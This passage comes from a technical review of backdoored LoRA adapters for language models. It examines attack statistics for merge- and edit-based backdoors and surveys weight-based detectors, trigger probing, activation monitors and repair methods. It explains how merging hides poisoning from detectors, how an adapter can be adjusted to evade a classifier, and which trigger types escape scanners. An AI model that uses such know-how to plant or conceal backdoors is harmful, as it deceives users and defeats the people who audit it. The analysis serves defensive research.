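On the safety judge, CBA's false trigger rate was two percentage points above the clean adapter's. The rates fit a test set of 148 inputs, in which CBA would have had ten false triggers and the clean adapter seven. Ten out of 148 is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 12%, so the real difference could be zero or several times larger than two points. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would require roughly 2,200 inputs for each adapter.

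The chatbot's 34.5% is far too high to be chance, but it may overstate how often ordinary conversations would contain slanted answers. Chen and colleagues count an input as trigger-free if it lacks the complete trigger. For sentence triggers, they removed part or all of the sentence. For topic triggers, they substituted a topic they describe as unrelated, but the substitutes they list for the chatbot are other politicians and public figures. The 34.5% therefore probably reflects how far the slant spreads to similar people, and the rate for questions about cooking could be much lower. The safety judge's 6.8% may also be higher than its rate on text with no part of the trigger.

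According to the paper's abstract, CBA reduces false triggers by 50–70% compared with baseline methods. On the safety judge, the reduction is 72% compared with the worst baseline, an adapter trained from scratch on poisoned data. Simple merging had fewer false triggers than CBA on the masking and medical adapters, but its attack success rates there were only 31% and 21%.

Attack success and false triggers tend to rise together as the poisoned adapter gets more weight in the merge. When Chen and colleagues merged the two chatbot adapters by plain averaging at three weights, attack success was 13%, 52% and 80%, and the false trigger rate was 8%, 18% and 42%. Reporting only one of these merges could make the method look either powerful or hard to detect. A fairer comparison holds the false trigger rate fixed. Interpolation between the published points suggests that plain averaging would reach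 about 71% attack success at CBA's false trigger rate of 34.5%, which would make CBA's advantage on the chatbot about 7 points. The same calculation gives about 15 points for the masking adapter.

Even at a low rate, false triggers can produce most of the unwanted outputs. Suppose 100 of a user's 10,000 requests contain the trigger, the attack success rate is 80% and the false trigger rate is 2%. The behaviour appears 80 times with the trigger and 198 times without it, so the user may well become suspicious before the trigger has had much effect.

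### Logit bias and distance from the trigger

A false trigger rate counts only visible outputs. To detect a weaker pull towards the attacker's output, Chen and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the two models give to certain words. Their measure, logit bias, is

the average over x and t of [M′(x)ₜ − M(x)ₜ],

where x runs over inputs without the complete trigger and t over tokens (words or pieces of words) related to the backdoor. M(x)ₜ is the probability of token t under the clean model, and M′(x)ₜ is its probability under the tampered one. Despite the name, the formula uses probabilities, not logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

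For example, suppose a brand name's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.30 while another word stays at 0.50. The logit bias for that token is 0.28. A model that always picks the most likely word would still output the other word, but one that samples would output the brand name about 30% of the time. The visible false trigger rate therefore depends on the user's sampling settings.

CBA's logit bias was 0.03 on the safety judge, 0.28 on the chatbot, 0.33 on the masking adapter and 0.26 on the medical one. The paper says CBA outperforms the other methods on this measure, but simple merging had a lower value on every adapter except the safety judge. Logit bias also depends on which tokens the evaluator lists, and averaging over many tokens can hide a large rise in one. Users can't calculate it without the clean adapter and some idea of the attacker's output.

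Chen and colleagues also plot the false trigger rate against the distance between a near-miss and the real trigger, and measure the area under the curve. If the rate is 0.8 at distance 0, 0.4 at distance 0.5 and 0 at distance 1, the area is 0.4. A smaller area suggests a more precise backdoor, but a backdoor that rarely works also has a small area. They omitted simple merging from these plots because of its low attack success.

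The distance scale differs between the two kinds of trigger. For sentence triggers, distance is based on the number of edits, and a distance of 1 means the trigger is completely absent. For topic triggers, it's based on cosine similarity, rescaled so that the least similar name in the list has a distance of 1. In the chatbot's list, that name is another political figure's, with a similarity of 0.86 to the real trigger. The chatbot's curve therefore stops well short of unrelated topics, and the area under it can't be compared with the area under the safety judge's curve.

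### Why an unchanged task score is weak evidence of stealth

Liu and colleagues treat good task performance as a meaningful sign of stealth, since a large drop would warn users off, but a steady score proves little. They also tested partial triggers, which set off insults 4.2% of the time and refusals 3.6% of the time, but gave no clean baseline.

The clearest counterexample is the masking adapter after further fine-tuning on backdoor examples. Chen and colleagues measured a task score of 0.9566, the same as the clean adapter's, but a false trigger rate of 61%. The same fine-tuning left the safety judge's score unchanged but raised its false trigger rate from 4.7% to 14.9%. Many of the trigger-free inputs in these tests presumably contained parts of the trigger, which the task benchmark's inputs would not.

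The benchmark also covers only what the adapter advertises. A coding adapter could become worse at writing in French or readier to answer harmful requests without losing any points on programming problems. There are signs of the second problem in *BackdoorLLM*, where the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model answered 21% of trigger-free harmful requests before modification and 27–38% after jailbreak training. (The 21% is one of the rates that may come from only 19 prompts.)

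### Repeated runs, cost and later changes

Confidence intervals like the one for the safety judge cover only the choice of test inputs, not variation between training runs. The CBA and *LoRATK* tables give single values without a spread. Evaluators who try several settings also bias the result if they choose the best one and report its score using the same test. Li and colleagues say they repeated their edits with *BadEdit* to get the best attack results, so their figures for that method are closer to a best case than an average.

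Training-free methods also take time and money that a comparison of merging times leaves out. Liu and colleagues put the one-time cost of rewriting their backdoor answers at under a dollar. If training the backdoor-only adapter takes 60 minutes and each merge takes one, while a rival method takes 20 minutes per target, merging takes less total time from the fourth target onwards. For each target, CBA also tests the influence of every row-and-column pair, and the chatbot adapter alone has 3,584 of them.

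Users often change an adapter or its base model after downloading it. *BackdoorLLM* tests two such changes on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, storing the weights at 4-bit precision (quantisation) and fine-tuning briefly on 100 clean examples. For refusal backdoors, average attack success fell from 84% to 81.5% after quantisation and to 38% after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, success ranged from 8.5% to 70%, depending on the trigger.

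Neither change had much effect on jailbreak backdoors, which succeeded 83% of the time under one change and 84% under the other, compared with an average of 84% elsewhere in the paper. The paper's own comparison appears to show a drop of about 13 points from 96%, but its five starting values are identical to the results for a different backdoor, which mislabels reviews.

These backdoors came from direct training and may be more robust than merged ones. Liu and colleagues tested one further merge, adding a safety adapter to their infected adapters. Attack success fell from 99.6% to 90.6% on medical questions and from 99.6% to 98.5% on coding. The strength tests on Llama suggest that attack success might fall much further for a backdoor that is already barely strong enough to work.

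### What BackdoorLLM standardises

BackdoorLLM is a benchmark for backdoors in language models, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes it as one of the first. It gives researchers a shared set of prompts, triggers, target behaviours and training code, and it reports results with and without the trigger.

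The same report mentions signs that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. *BackdoorLLM* finds this for attacks that corrupt a model's written reasoning, but it also finds that *BadEdit* becomes less effective on larger models. A finding about one kind of attack in the benchmark may therefore not apply to a merge or an edit.

BackdoorLLM was not designed to test shared task adapters. Its main attacks use LoRA only as an efficient way to train a backdoor into a general model. None of them merges a backdoor into an adapter with an advertised task, so the benchmark can't measure how well the adapter still performs that task. It also gives no figure for how often real users would supply the triggers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested defences only against poisoned training data, and mostly in single exchanges rather than longer conversations.

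### A minimum set of measurements

Two training-free methods would be comparable if researchers tested both on the same public adapters and base models, with the same triggers and backdoor objectives, and reported the following:

1. Attack success for each objective separately, with the clean adapter's rate on the same triggered inputs.
2. False trigger rates for ordinary task inputs, unrelated requests and near-misses, reported separately and with the number of inputs. The clean adapter needs the same tests.
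3. Results at several merge or edit strengths, so that readers can compare attack success at equal false trigger rates.
4. The scoring rule and sampling settings, with a human check of some of the outputs.
5. The advertised task score, together with tests of a few other abilities and of harmful requests without the trigger.
6. The range of results over several independent runs, including any new training of the backdoor.
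7. The one-time cost, including failed attempts, and the cost of each additional target.
8. Attack success after quantisation, after a merge with another benign adapter and after a short round of clean fine-tuning.

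## Finding a backdoor from the adapter's weights

Someone who tests an adapter by running it can miss a backdoor because they don't know the trigger. But the adapter file contains every entry of the matrices A and B, and the backdoor can only act through those numbers. A weight-based detector computes a score from the file without needing the trigger, and usually without running the model, so it can check thousands of adapters quickly.

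Poisoned training might leave a mark in an adapter's weights. An ordinary task mostly adjusts abilities the model already has, whereas a backdoor is a single simple rule that must override the model's usual behavior. Such a rule might require a large change in a few directions, which would make ΔW unusually large or concentrated. Experiments only partly support this idea.

### Singular values, norm and energy

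The strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … in the singular value decomposition of ΔW are called its singular values. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 that aren't zero for each matrix it changes. Three quantities summarise them:

- The energy is the sum of their squares, σ₁² + σ₂² + …, which equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of ΔW.
- The norm is the square root of the energy and measures the overall size of the update.
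- The share of energy in the largest singular value is σ₁² divided by the energy. It measures how far a single direction dominates.

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the energy is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, the norm is about 3.3, and the largest value has 9/11 of the energy, or 82%. With three equal values, each would have 33%. Some papers divide the largest singular value by the sum of the values without squaring them, which gives 3/5, or 60%, in the first example.

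Two other common statistics are spectral entropy, which is lower when a few singular values dominate, and kurtosis, which is higher when a few numbers lie far from the rest.

All of these quantities depend only on the product BA, not on how it is split between the two matrices. The α/r factor changes the norm but not the shares. The calculation also takes little compute, because B and A can be reduced to a 16 by 16 matrix with the same non-zero singular values as the full 4096 by 4096 update.

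### PEFTGuard and the raw weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) gives a neural network the raw updates instead of summary statistics. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, the input is the query and value updates from all 32 layers, just over a billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses them, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

The classifier needs labelled examples, so Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. They trained the backdoored ones on data that was 5% poisoned. For the two text-classification datasets, the trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure or a biblical writing style. They trained the classifier on 80% of the adapters and tested it on the rest.

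When the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters, detection accuracy on Llama 2 was between 98.3% and 100% for every combination of dataset and attack. In one of these settings, 100 training adapters were enough to reach 97% accuracy. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters reached about 99% accuracy on rank-8 adapters and 100% on rank-16 adapters, which are common ranks for shared adapters.

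The labels in PADBench record whether an adapter was trained on poisoned data, not whether its backdoor works. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept backdoored adapters with low attack success rates because a weak backdoor can still do harm. PEFTGuard's high accuracy therefore means that it detects the effects of poisoned training, which an attacker who merges or edits weights may not reproduce.

PEFTGuard did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of the four attacks on news classification in turn and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector's scores were more informative than its verdicts, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.99 across the 12 pairings. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5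 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the fixed-sentence attack had 64% accuracy on the writing-style attack but an AUC of 0.965, so it ranked the adapters well but put the cut-off in the wrong place.

Training on three attacks at once, with a modified training method and an average of several classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth attack to 90–95%.

A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training. It rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Chance is very unlikely to produce a perfectly reversed ranking, so the classifier must have learned some property of the weights that correlates with poisoning in ordinary LoRA and with clean training in AdaLoRA.

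Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who can train a copy of the detector and then adjust a finished adapter to evade it. In one setting, about two-thirds of the adapters escaped detection, task accuracy didn't change, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that adapters lose too much performance when they are adjusted to escape detection.

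### Twenty statistics from one layer

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) describes a detector that uses far less information. It reads only the four attention updates at layer 21. For each update, it computes the largest singular value, the norm, the unsquared share of the largest singular value, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis of the matrix entries. Logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

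They trained a separate detector for each of three base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with two or three billion weights. Each detector learned from 400 clean adapters, covering tasks such as coding and question answering, and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned adapters had 1% to 5% of their training data poisoned, with either a rare word or a short contextual phrase as the trigger. When tested on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model, none of the three detectors made a mistake.

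Fifty clean adapters are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since zero false alarms in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The test also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set. The paper describes applying LoRA at layer 21, so the adapters may have changed only that layer, whereas shared adapters usually change many.

The most useful statistic differed between models. When each statistic was used alone and averaged over the four attention matrices, the unsquared share worked best on Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis on Llama (0.98) and entropy on Gemma (0.82). The norm was the weakest on all three, at 0.57 to 0.61. For some statistics, the direction of the difference can reverse from one model to another, so each base model needs its own labelled training set.

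In one case, the weights even revealed the backdoor's intended output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of the attention output update in the Llama adapters and looked up the 20 words it promoted most. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the intended word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list. The detector also caught weaker poisoning that this lookup did not reveal.

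### One norm statistic on one small model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, from May 2026, points to a different sign of a backdoor. Its adapters classify prompts for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and change all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of 28 layers. The study calculates the norm of BA for each of these 196 matrices, adjusts it for the size of the matrix, and then takes the standard deviation of the 196 norms. This standard deviation perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones.

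The separation was narrow. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 0.0001. A complete separation of 34 adapters is very unlikely to be due to chance, but four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable cut-off. If the cut-off is the highest value among those four, a fifth clean adapter from the same source has a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

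The study then repeated the test on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645, and none of the other 18 statistics did better than 0.70. On this model, the random starting point of training affected the norms more than the poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the average by about a quarter of the spread among clean adapters, compared with about four times the spread on the small model.

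On a Llama model with one billion weights, the original statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but four others perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would do this one time in ten, and the study had 19 statistics to choose from. The cut-off set at rank 16 also didn't work at other ranks. It missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, although the statistic still separated the two groups at each rank. Since the adapter's configuration file gives its rank, a defender could use a different cut-off for each rank.

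On the small Qwen model, measures of concentration mostly performed near chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. The study treats this as a decisive rejection of the idea that a backdoor appears as a few dominant directions. Its own data don't support so strong a conclusion, because lower spectral entropy in the feed-forward matrices, which means more concentration, identified poisoned adapters with an AUC of 0.917. The norm was still the best indicator in this study, but it was the worst in the work by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The two studies differ in base model, task and modules, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make a universal sign of poisoning unlikely.

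The norms also grew more in the feed-forward matrices (2–3% on average) than in the attention matrices (at most 1.4%). The study tested which matrices the backdoor depended on by running one poisoned adapter on triggered inputs and replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in four mid-to-late layers cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with the value matrix never brought it below 47%. This agrees with the experiments in *LoRATK*, where deleting the feed-forward part removed the backdoor.

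### Z-PEFT and unfamiliar attacks

A detector that screens uploads from strangers will meet attacks that were not in its training data. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) is designed for that situation. Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. For every head, Z-PEFT computes 16 statistics for each of the query update, the value update and their sum. This gives 49,152 numbers for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard takes as input. Logistic regression then computes the score from these numbers.

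They expected such summaries to work better on new attacks than raw weights, whose extra detail a classifier could tie to one trigger. In the main test, they trained on PADBench's news-classification adapters from three attacks and tested on those from the fourth. The table gives the AUC for each attack left out. PEFTGuard has two columns. One gives results from Pitzalis and colleagues, who limited its training to 24 hours, and the other gives results that Sun and colleagues had already published for the same four cases, using their improved training method.

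| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, as published | February detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT clearly beats the time-limited version of PEFTGuard. Against the published version, it is better on one attack, level on one and worse on two. The data splits may differ, so small gaps mean little. Z-PEFT's main advantage is its short training time, 31 minutes for the whole procedure.

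The February detector did no better than chance overall, but the version Pitzalis and colleagues describe has five features in total and appears to predate the 20-feature detector. The result is a reason for caution about compressing an adapter into a few numbers, but it doesn't test the current method.

Z-PEFT can also perform poorly on attacks and LoRA variants missing from its training set. Even after training on a wide mixture of datasets, ranks and LoRA variants, it had an AUC of only 0.635 on one unfamiliar attack that makes the model produce toxic text. When it was trained without AdaLoRA adapters, its AUC on them was 0.26, which means that clean adapters were again usually ranked as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Two very different detectors fail in the same direction on AdaLoRA, which suggests that the cause lies in the weights rather than in either classifier.

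Z-PEFT's accuracy figures of 89% to 97% on the four attacks in the table rely on a cut-off chosen with knowledge of how many test adapters were backdoored. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the figures as a measure of how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, not of how the detector would perform in use. They also note that PADBench has only query and value updates. Results on it therefore can't show whether a detector would work on feed-forward updates, and a scanning service would need separate tests for every module it claims to cover.

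### The test on CBA's merged adapters

The detectors described so far were trained and mainly tested on adapters whose training data had been poisoned. Chen and colleagues instead tested PEFTGuard on adapters they had made with CBA by merging a poisoned adapter into a public one. PEFTGuard classified all the adapters as clean, including the poisoned ones, for each of the four target adapters.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the merge, after which the backdoor can no longer be isolated cleanly in the weights. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. When discussing the result, they don't mention which adapters they trained PEFTGuard on. This matters a great deal because in tests by Sun and colleagues, PEFTGuard often behaved like a detector that calls everything clean when it faced unfamiliar attacks, with exactly 50% accuracy in six pairings. The AUC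 in those cases was between 0.66 and 0.85, so its scores still partly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. Chen and colleagues report no AUC for PEFTGuard, so it's unclear whether it ranked their poisoned adapters any higher than the clean ones.

Their adapters also differ from PADBench's in ways unrelated to merging, such as the artificial training inputs and the varied settings of the public adapters. Two of the four backdoors respond to a topic, which no PADBench attack does. Topic triggers can't fully explain the failure, though, because PEFTGuard also missed the two backdoors triggered by fixed sentences. A fair test would be to train PEFTGuard on many CBA adapters for one base model and test it on others. If it still failed, the claim that merging removes the mark would be much stronger.

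It is hard to predict how well a detector would do on the training-free merges in *LoRATK*. The merged update contains the backdoor's update, but its norm and singular values depend on both adapters, so a cut-off based on unmerged adapters may not apply. Merging can also leave traces, such as the unusual rank of a stacked adapter. Such a trace is a reason to ask how someone made the file, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor, because honest users merge adapters too.

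A ROME edit, which is computed from a formula, has rank 1, so all of its energy is in one singular value. An adapter containing only that edit would look as concentrated as possible, but so would a benign rank-1 adapter. Once the edit is part of a task adapter, the statistics depend on the rest of the update. And since the adapter was not trained on poisoned data, there is no reason to expect the small shifts in norm that the May 2026 study measured.

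### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Even a detector that works well on every kind of backdoor would raise mostly false alarms if backdoored adapters are rare. For example, if 10 of a platform's 100,000 adapters are backdoored, a detector that catches 99% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 10 backdoored adapters and 1,000 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
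|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | about 10 | about 0.1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only about one flagged adapter in 100 is backdoored. A platform that deleted every flagged adapter would remove roughly 1,000 harmless ones along with ten backdoored ones. This problem doesn't show up in the test sets by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues because half of the adapters in them are backdoored. With that mixture, about 99% of the adapters flagged by the same detector would be backdoored.

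Nobody knows how many shared adapters have backdoors, and the share of alarms that are real depends on that number. If there were 1,000 backdoored adapters instead of 10, about half the alarms would be real. To reach the same share with only 10, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Showing that a detector's rate is that low would require testing it on roughly 30,000 clean adapters with no false alarms, and that is more than twice the total number of adapters in PADBench. The clean adapters would also have to come from many different publishers, because real uploads vary far more in task, rank and training method than a set made by one team.

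A clean result from such a detector lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in a million, provided the 99% detection rate holds for the attack actually used. If the detector misses every backdoor made with that attack, as PEFTGuard did on the CBA adapters, the chance stays at about one in 10,000.

### What scanning is still good for

Weight scanning is most useful as a first sorting step. In the example above, it would narrow 100,000 adapters to about 1,010 for closer testing. If a behavioural test took ten minutes per adapter, testing the flagged ones would take about a week of computing time, compared with almost two years for the whole collection. Scanning with the norm statistic from the May 2026 study takes under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor.

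For this purpose, a ranking is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. The detectors often ranked unfamiliar attacks fairly well even where their cut-offs failed, so a platform could test the most suspicious adapters first and continue until its budget runs out. It would want separate rankings for each base model, LoRA rank and LoRA variant, because the scores transfer poorly between some of them.

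Scanning also suits familiar kinds of backdoor. All the main detectors did well at finding these in new adapters, so attackers who reuse a published poisoning method run a real risk of being caught. Merging the same backdoor into many adapters may also help a defender, because a stacked merge keeps the rows and columns of the backdoor-only adapter, changed at most by a scaling factor. A platform that had found one infected adapter could search others for the same rows and columns, much as antivirus software looks for known pieces of code. This follows from the algebra of stacking, but it would need testing on real adapters before anyone relied on it.

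## Testing an adapter's behaviour and removing a backdoor

A weight scan can rank adapters by suspicion, but someone has to run an adapter to see what it does. The difficulty is that the tester doesn't know the trigger. Suppose one prompt in a million activates the backdoor. A tester who tries 10,000 random prompts will miss it with probability

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99,

and would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of activating it once.

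Testing is more likely to activate a backdoor if the prompts resemble real use, since the trigger often has to be something users write themselves. If one request in 1,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor then works 80% of the time, 10,000 realistic prompts should activate it about eight times, and the chance of never activating it is about one in 3,000. Rare triggers are still hard to find this way. The tester also has to notice the backdoor's output, which is easy if it is an insult and much harder if it is a slanted opinion.

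### Probing near likely triggers

A backdoor often responds to text that resembles its trigger, so a tester can find it without knowing the exact trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026), Travis Lelle measured how close the text has to be. The adapters in the study judge whether a prompt is an attack on a language model, and the backdoor makes them label attacks as harmless. The trigger cites a section of one RFC, a numbered document from the series that defines internet standards.

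Lelle wrote 42 prefixes in ten categories, put each one in front of the attack prompts in the test set, and recorded how many of those prompts the adapter classified as harmless. The table shows seven of the categories for a clean adapter and for two adapters with different numbers of poisoned training examples.

| Prefix | Clean (%) | 20 poisoned examples (%) | 50 poisoned examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
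| The trigger itself | 0 | 53 | 100 |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 0 | 26 | 96 |
| RFC citations without a section number | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| ISO, NIST and similar citations with a section number | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| The same organisations without a section number | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Rare, meaningless phrases | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The letters RFC caused nearly all of the effect, although Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any authority followed by a numbered section. A tester who tried any RFC citation would have found the stronger backdoor at once, but one who tried only ISO and NIST citations would have seen a weak effect on that adapter and almost none on the other.

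The detector built on this result uses 21 prefixes and computes their mean success rate and the gap between the best prefix and that mean. For the adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the best prefix succeeded 53% of the time and the mean was 9%, a gap of 44 points, compared with 2 points for the clean adapter. A large gap with a low mean points to a narrow backdoor, while a high mean points to one that many prefixes can activate.

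Lelle tested the detector on the 34 adapters used for the norm statistic, 4 clean and 30 poisoned. The gap and the mean each separated the two groups perfectly, even when the trigger was not among the prefixes, as long as the other RFC citations were. Without any RFC citations, the gap flagged 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean flagged 26, with no false alarms. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors, made with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. As with the norm statistic, the cut-offs are based on only four clean adapters.

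The cut-off for the gap carried over to other base models better than the weight statistics did. It flagged all six poisoned adapters for a larger Qwen model and passed the clean one, and flagged all three poisoned adapters for a small Llama model. But the Llama backdoor responded to a different part of the same trigger, the common word at the start. In the two Llama adapters with a reliable backdoor, prefixes that began with that word activated it 84–90% of the time, while other prefixes did so 6–10% of the time. Lelle has no explanation for why the backdoor depended on different words in the two models, so a tester can't yet predict which probes a given model would respond to.

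A second trigger was a longer phrase made mostly of common words, and the backdoor responded only to close variants of it. When no probe resembled the phrase, the gap did not distinguish a clean adapter (2.9 points) from three poisoned ones (1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points). The mean clearly identified two of the three poisoned adapters.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This would help a tester who doesn't know the trigger. However, the training may have weakened the model's refusals generally, in which case the other words are not triggers.

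Lelle's detector also benefits from testing a two-way classifier, which can go wrong on an attack prompt in only one way, so the tester knows which error to count. With a chatbot or a coding adapter, the tester would have to guess the unwanted behaviour as well as the trigger.

A tester can search for a prefix that flips the adapter's answers instead of relying on a fixed list. Lelle tried a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, an older method of this kind, on three clean and three poisoned adapters, and it separated the two groups perfectly. The study describes the poisoned adapters as fully effective, but they had only 15 poisoned examples each, and earlier results in the study give such adapters an average success rate of 31%. Lelle also tested STRIP, which mixes extra text into an input and treats an unusually stable answer as a sign of a trigger. On the same six adapters, it ranked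 every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one, because the clean adapters gave stable answers while the poisoned adapters' answers sometimes followed the trigger and sometimes the added text.

### Watching the input and the model's internal activity

A defender can also check each request as it arrives. ONION uses a language model to measure how unexpected each word in an input is, because a trigger inserted into an ordinary sentence may make the text less fluent. LLMScan estimates how much different parts of the model's computation influence its output, then uses a trained classifier to detect patterns that look like a backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on CBA, which merges a poisoned adapter with the clean one it was trained to match.

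| Adapter | Trigger | ONION: poisoned samples found (%) | LLMScan: poisoned cases found (%) | LLMScan: clean cases passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | Sentence | 5.3 | 71.9 | 93.1 |
| Chatbot | Topic | 0 | 21.6 | 95.7 |
| Masking | Sentence | 3.4 | 89.2 | 86.0 |
| Medical questions | Topic | 0 | 25.5 | 98.6 |

ONION found almost nothing because it looks for words that stand out from their surroundings. Older backdoors often used a rare word as the trigger, but a fluent sentence or an ordinary topic contains no such word. LLMScan did well on the two sentence triggers, though it also flagged 14% of clean cases for the masking adapter.

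The LLMScan rates need to be read with some caution because Chen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.6% for the safety judge in a separate table, which is lower than the rates above for both poisoned and clean cases. Overall accuracy on the same adapters would fall between those two rates, so the tables must come from different tests or cover different sets of adapters.

The second table allows a direct comparison of the merged adapters with the same poisoned adapters before the merge. After the merge, LLMScan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the safety judge, from 0.71 to 0.64 on the chatbot, from 0.94 to 0.88 on the masking adapter, and from 0.87 to 0.51, about chance level, on the medical adapter. These drops are better evidence that merging hides a backdoor than the failure of the weight-based detector PEFTGuard is, because the poisoned adapter stays the same and only the merge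 changes.

Other work uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a result in which such probes detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and without knowledge of the trigger. The result comes from controlled models and, according to the paper, may not hold for another model family or against an attacker who prepares for the probe.

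### Recovering the trigger from the model

Some newer scanners try to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce text from its training data, collects phrases that recur, and tests each one for the unusual outputs and attention patterns that a trigger causes. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's target, and it doesn't retrain the model.

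The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 benign models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. In a harder test on six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger for most of them.

Independent tests suggest that the scanner's performance depends heavily on the kind of trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a trial of the released version in which the scanner ranked the true trigger first on a public model with a fixed trigger. It gave that model a detection score of 0.86, while no clean model scored above 0.38. It flagged none of 18 other poisoned models, which were biased about particular names and had no explicit trigger phrase. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17. The scanner did extract fragments of the biased content from all 18, and a person reading those fragments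 might have noticed the bias.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines the assumption that a backdoored model's output will reveal its trigger. The test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the franchise, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only free generation, not the scanner's later steps. Still, topic triggers like those in two of CBA's adapters are probably more like this trigger than like a fixed phrase.

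Because the scanner relies on memorised examples, it may miss some training-free attacks. A merge attack uses a backdoor-only adapter that was trained on poisoned examples, and the merged model may still reproduce some of them. A closed-form edit involves no such training, so the scanner may find nothing to extract.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, rather than by specific strings. They assumed that the tester already knows the bad behaviour, and searched for changes inside the model that produce it. The search recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger. This further training takes far more compute than a scan.

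### Repair with a second adapter

Anyone who still has the adapter as a separate file can remove its backdoor completely by deleting the file. Users who want to keep the adapter's skill need to repair it instead.

Liu and colleagues (2024) tried adding a defensive adapter to an infected one. They assumed the defender knew the trigger, yet the share of answers containing the attacker's brand name fell only from 92.5% to 75%, which is probably seven fewer answers out of 40. A defender who knows the trigger could simply block inputs that contain it, at least when it is a fixed phrase. The defensive adapter would be more useful if it worked against unknown triggers, but the experiment didn't test that.

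### LoRA-Patch

Huo and colleagues designed LoRA-Patch for a user who trusts the base model, doubts the adapter and doesn't know the trigger. It builds on the observation that a safety-trained model represents harmful and harmless requests differently. Subtracting the average internal state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a refusal direction at each layer. In a comparison on Llama 3.1, a clean adapter shifted this direction moderately, and five backdoored adapters shifted it much more.

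The method has four steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts, none of them containing the trigger, through the base model alone and through the base model with the adapter.
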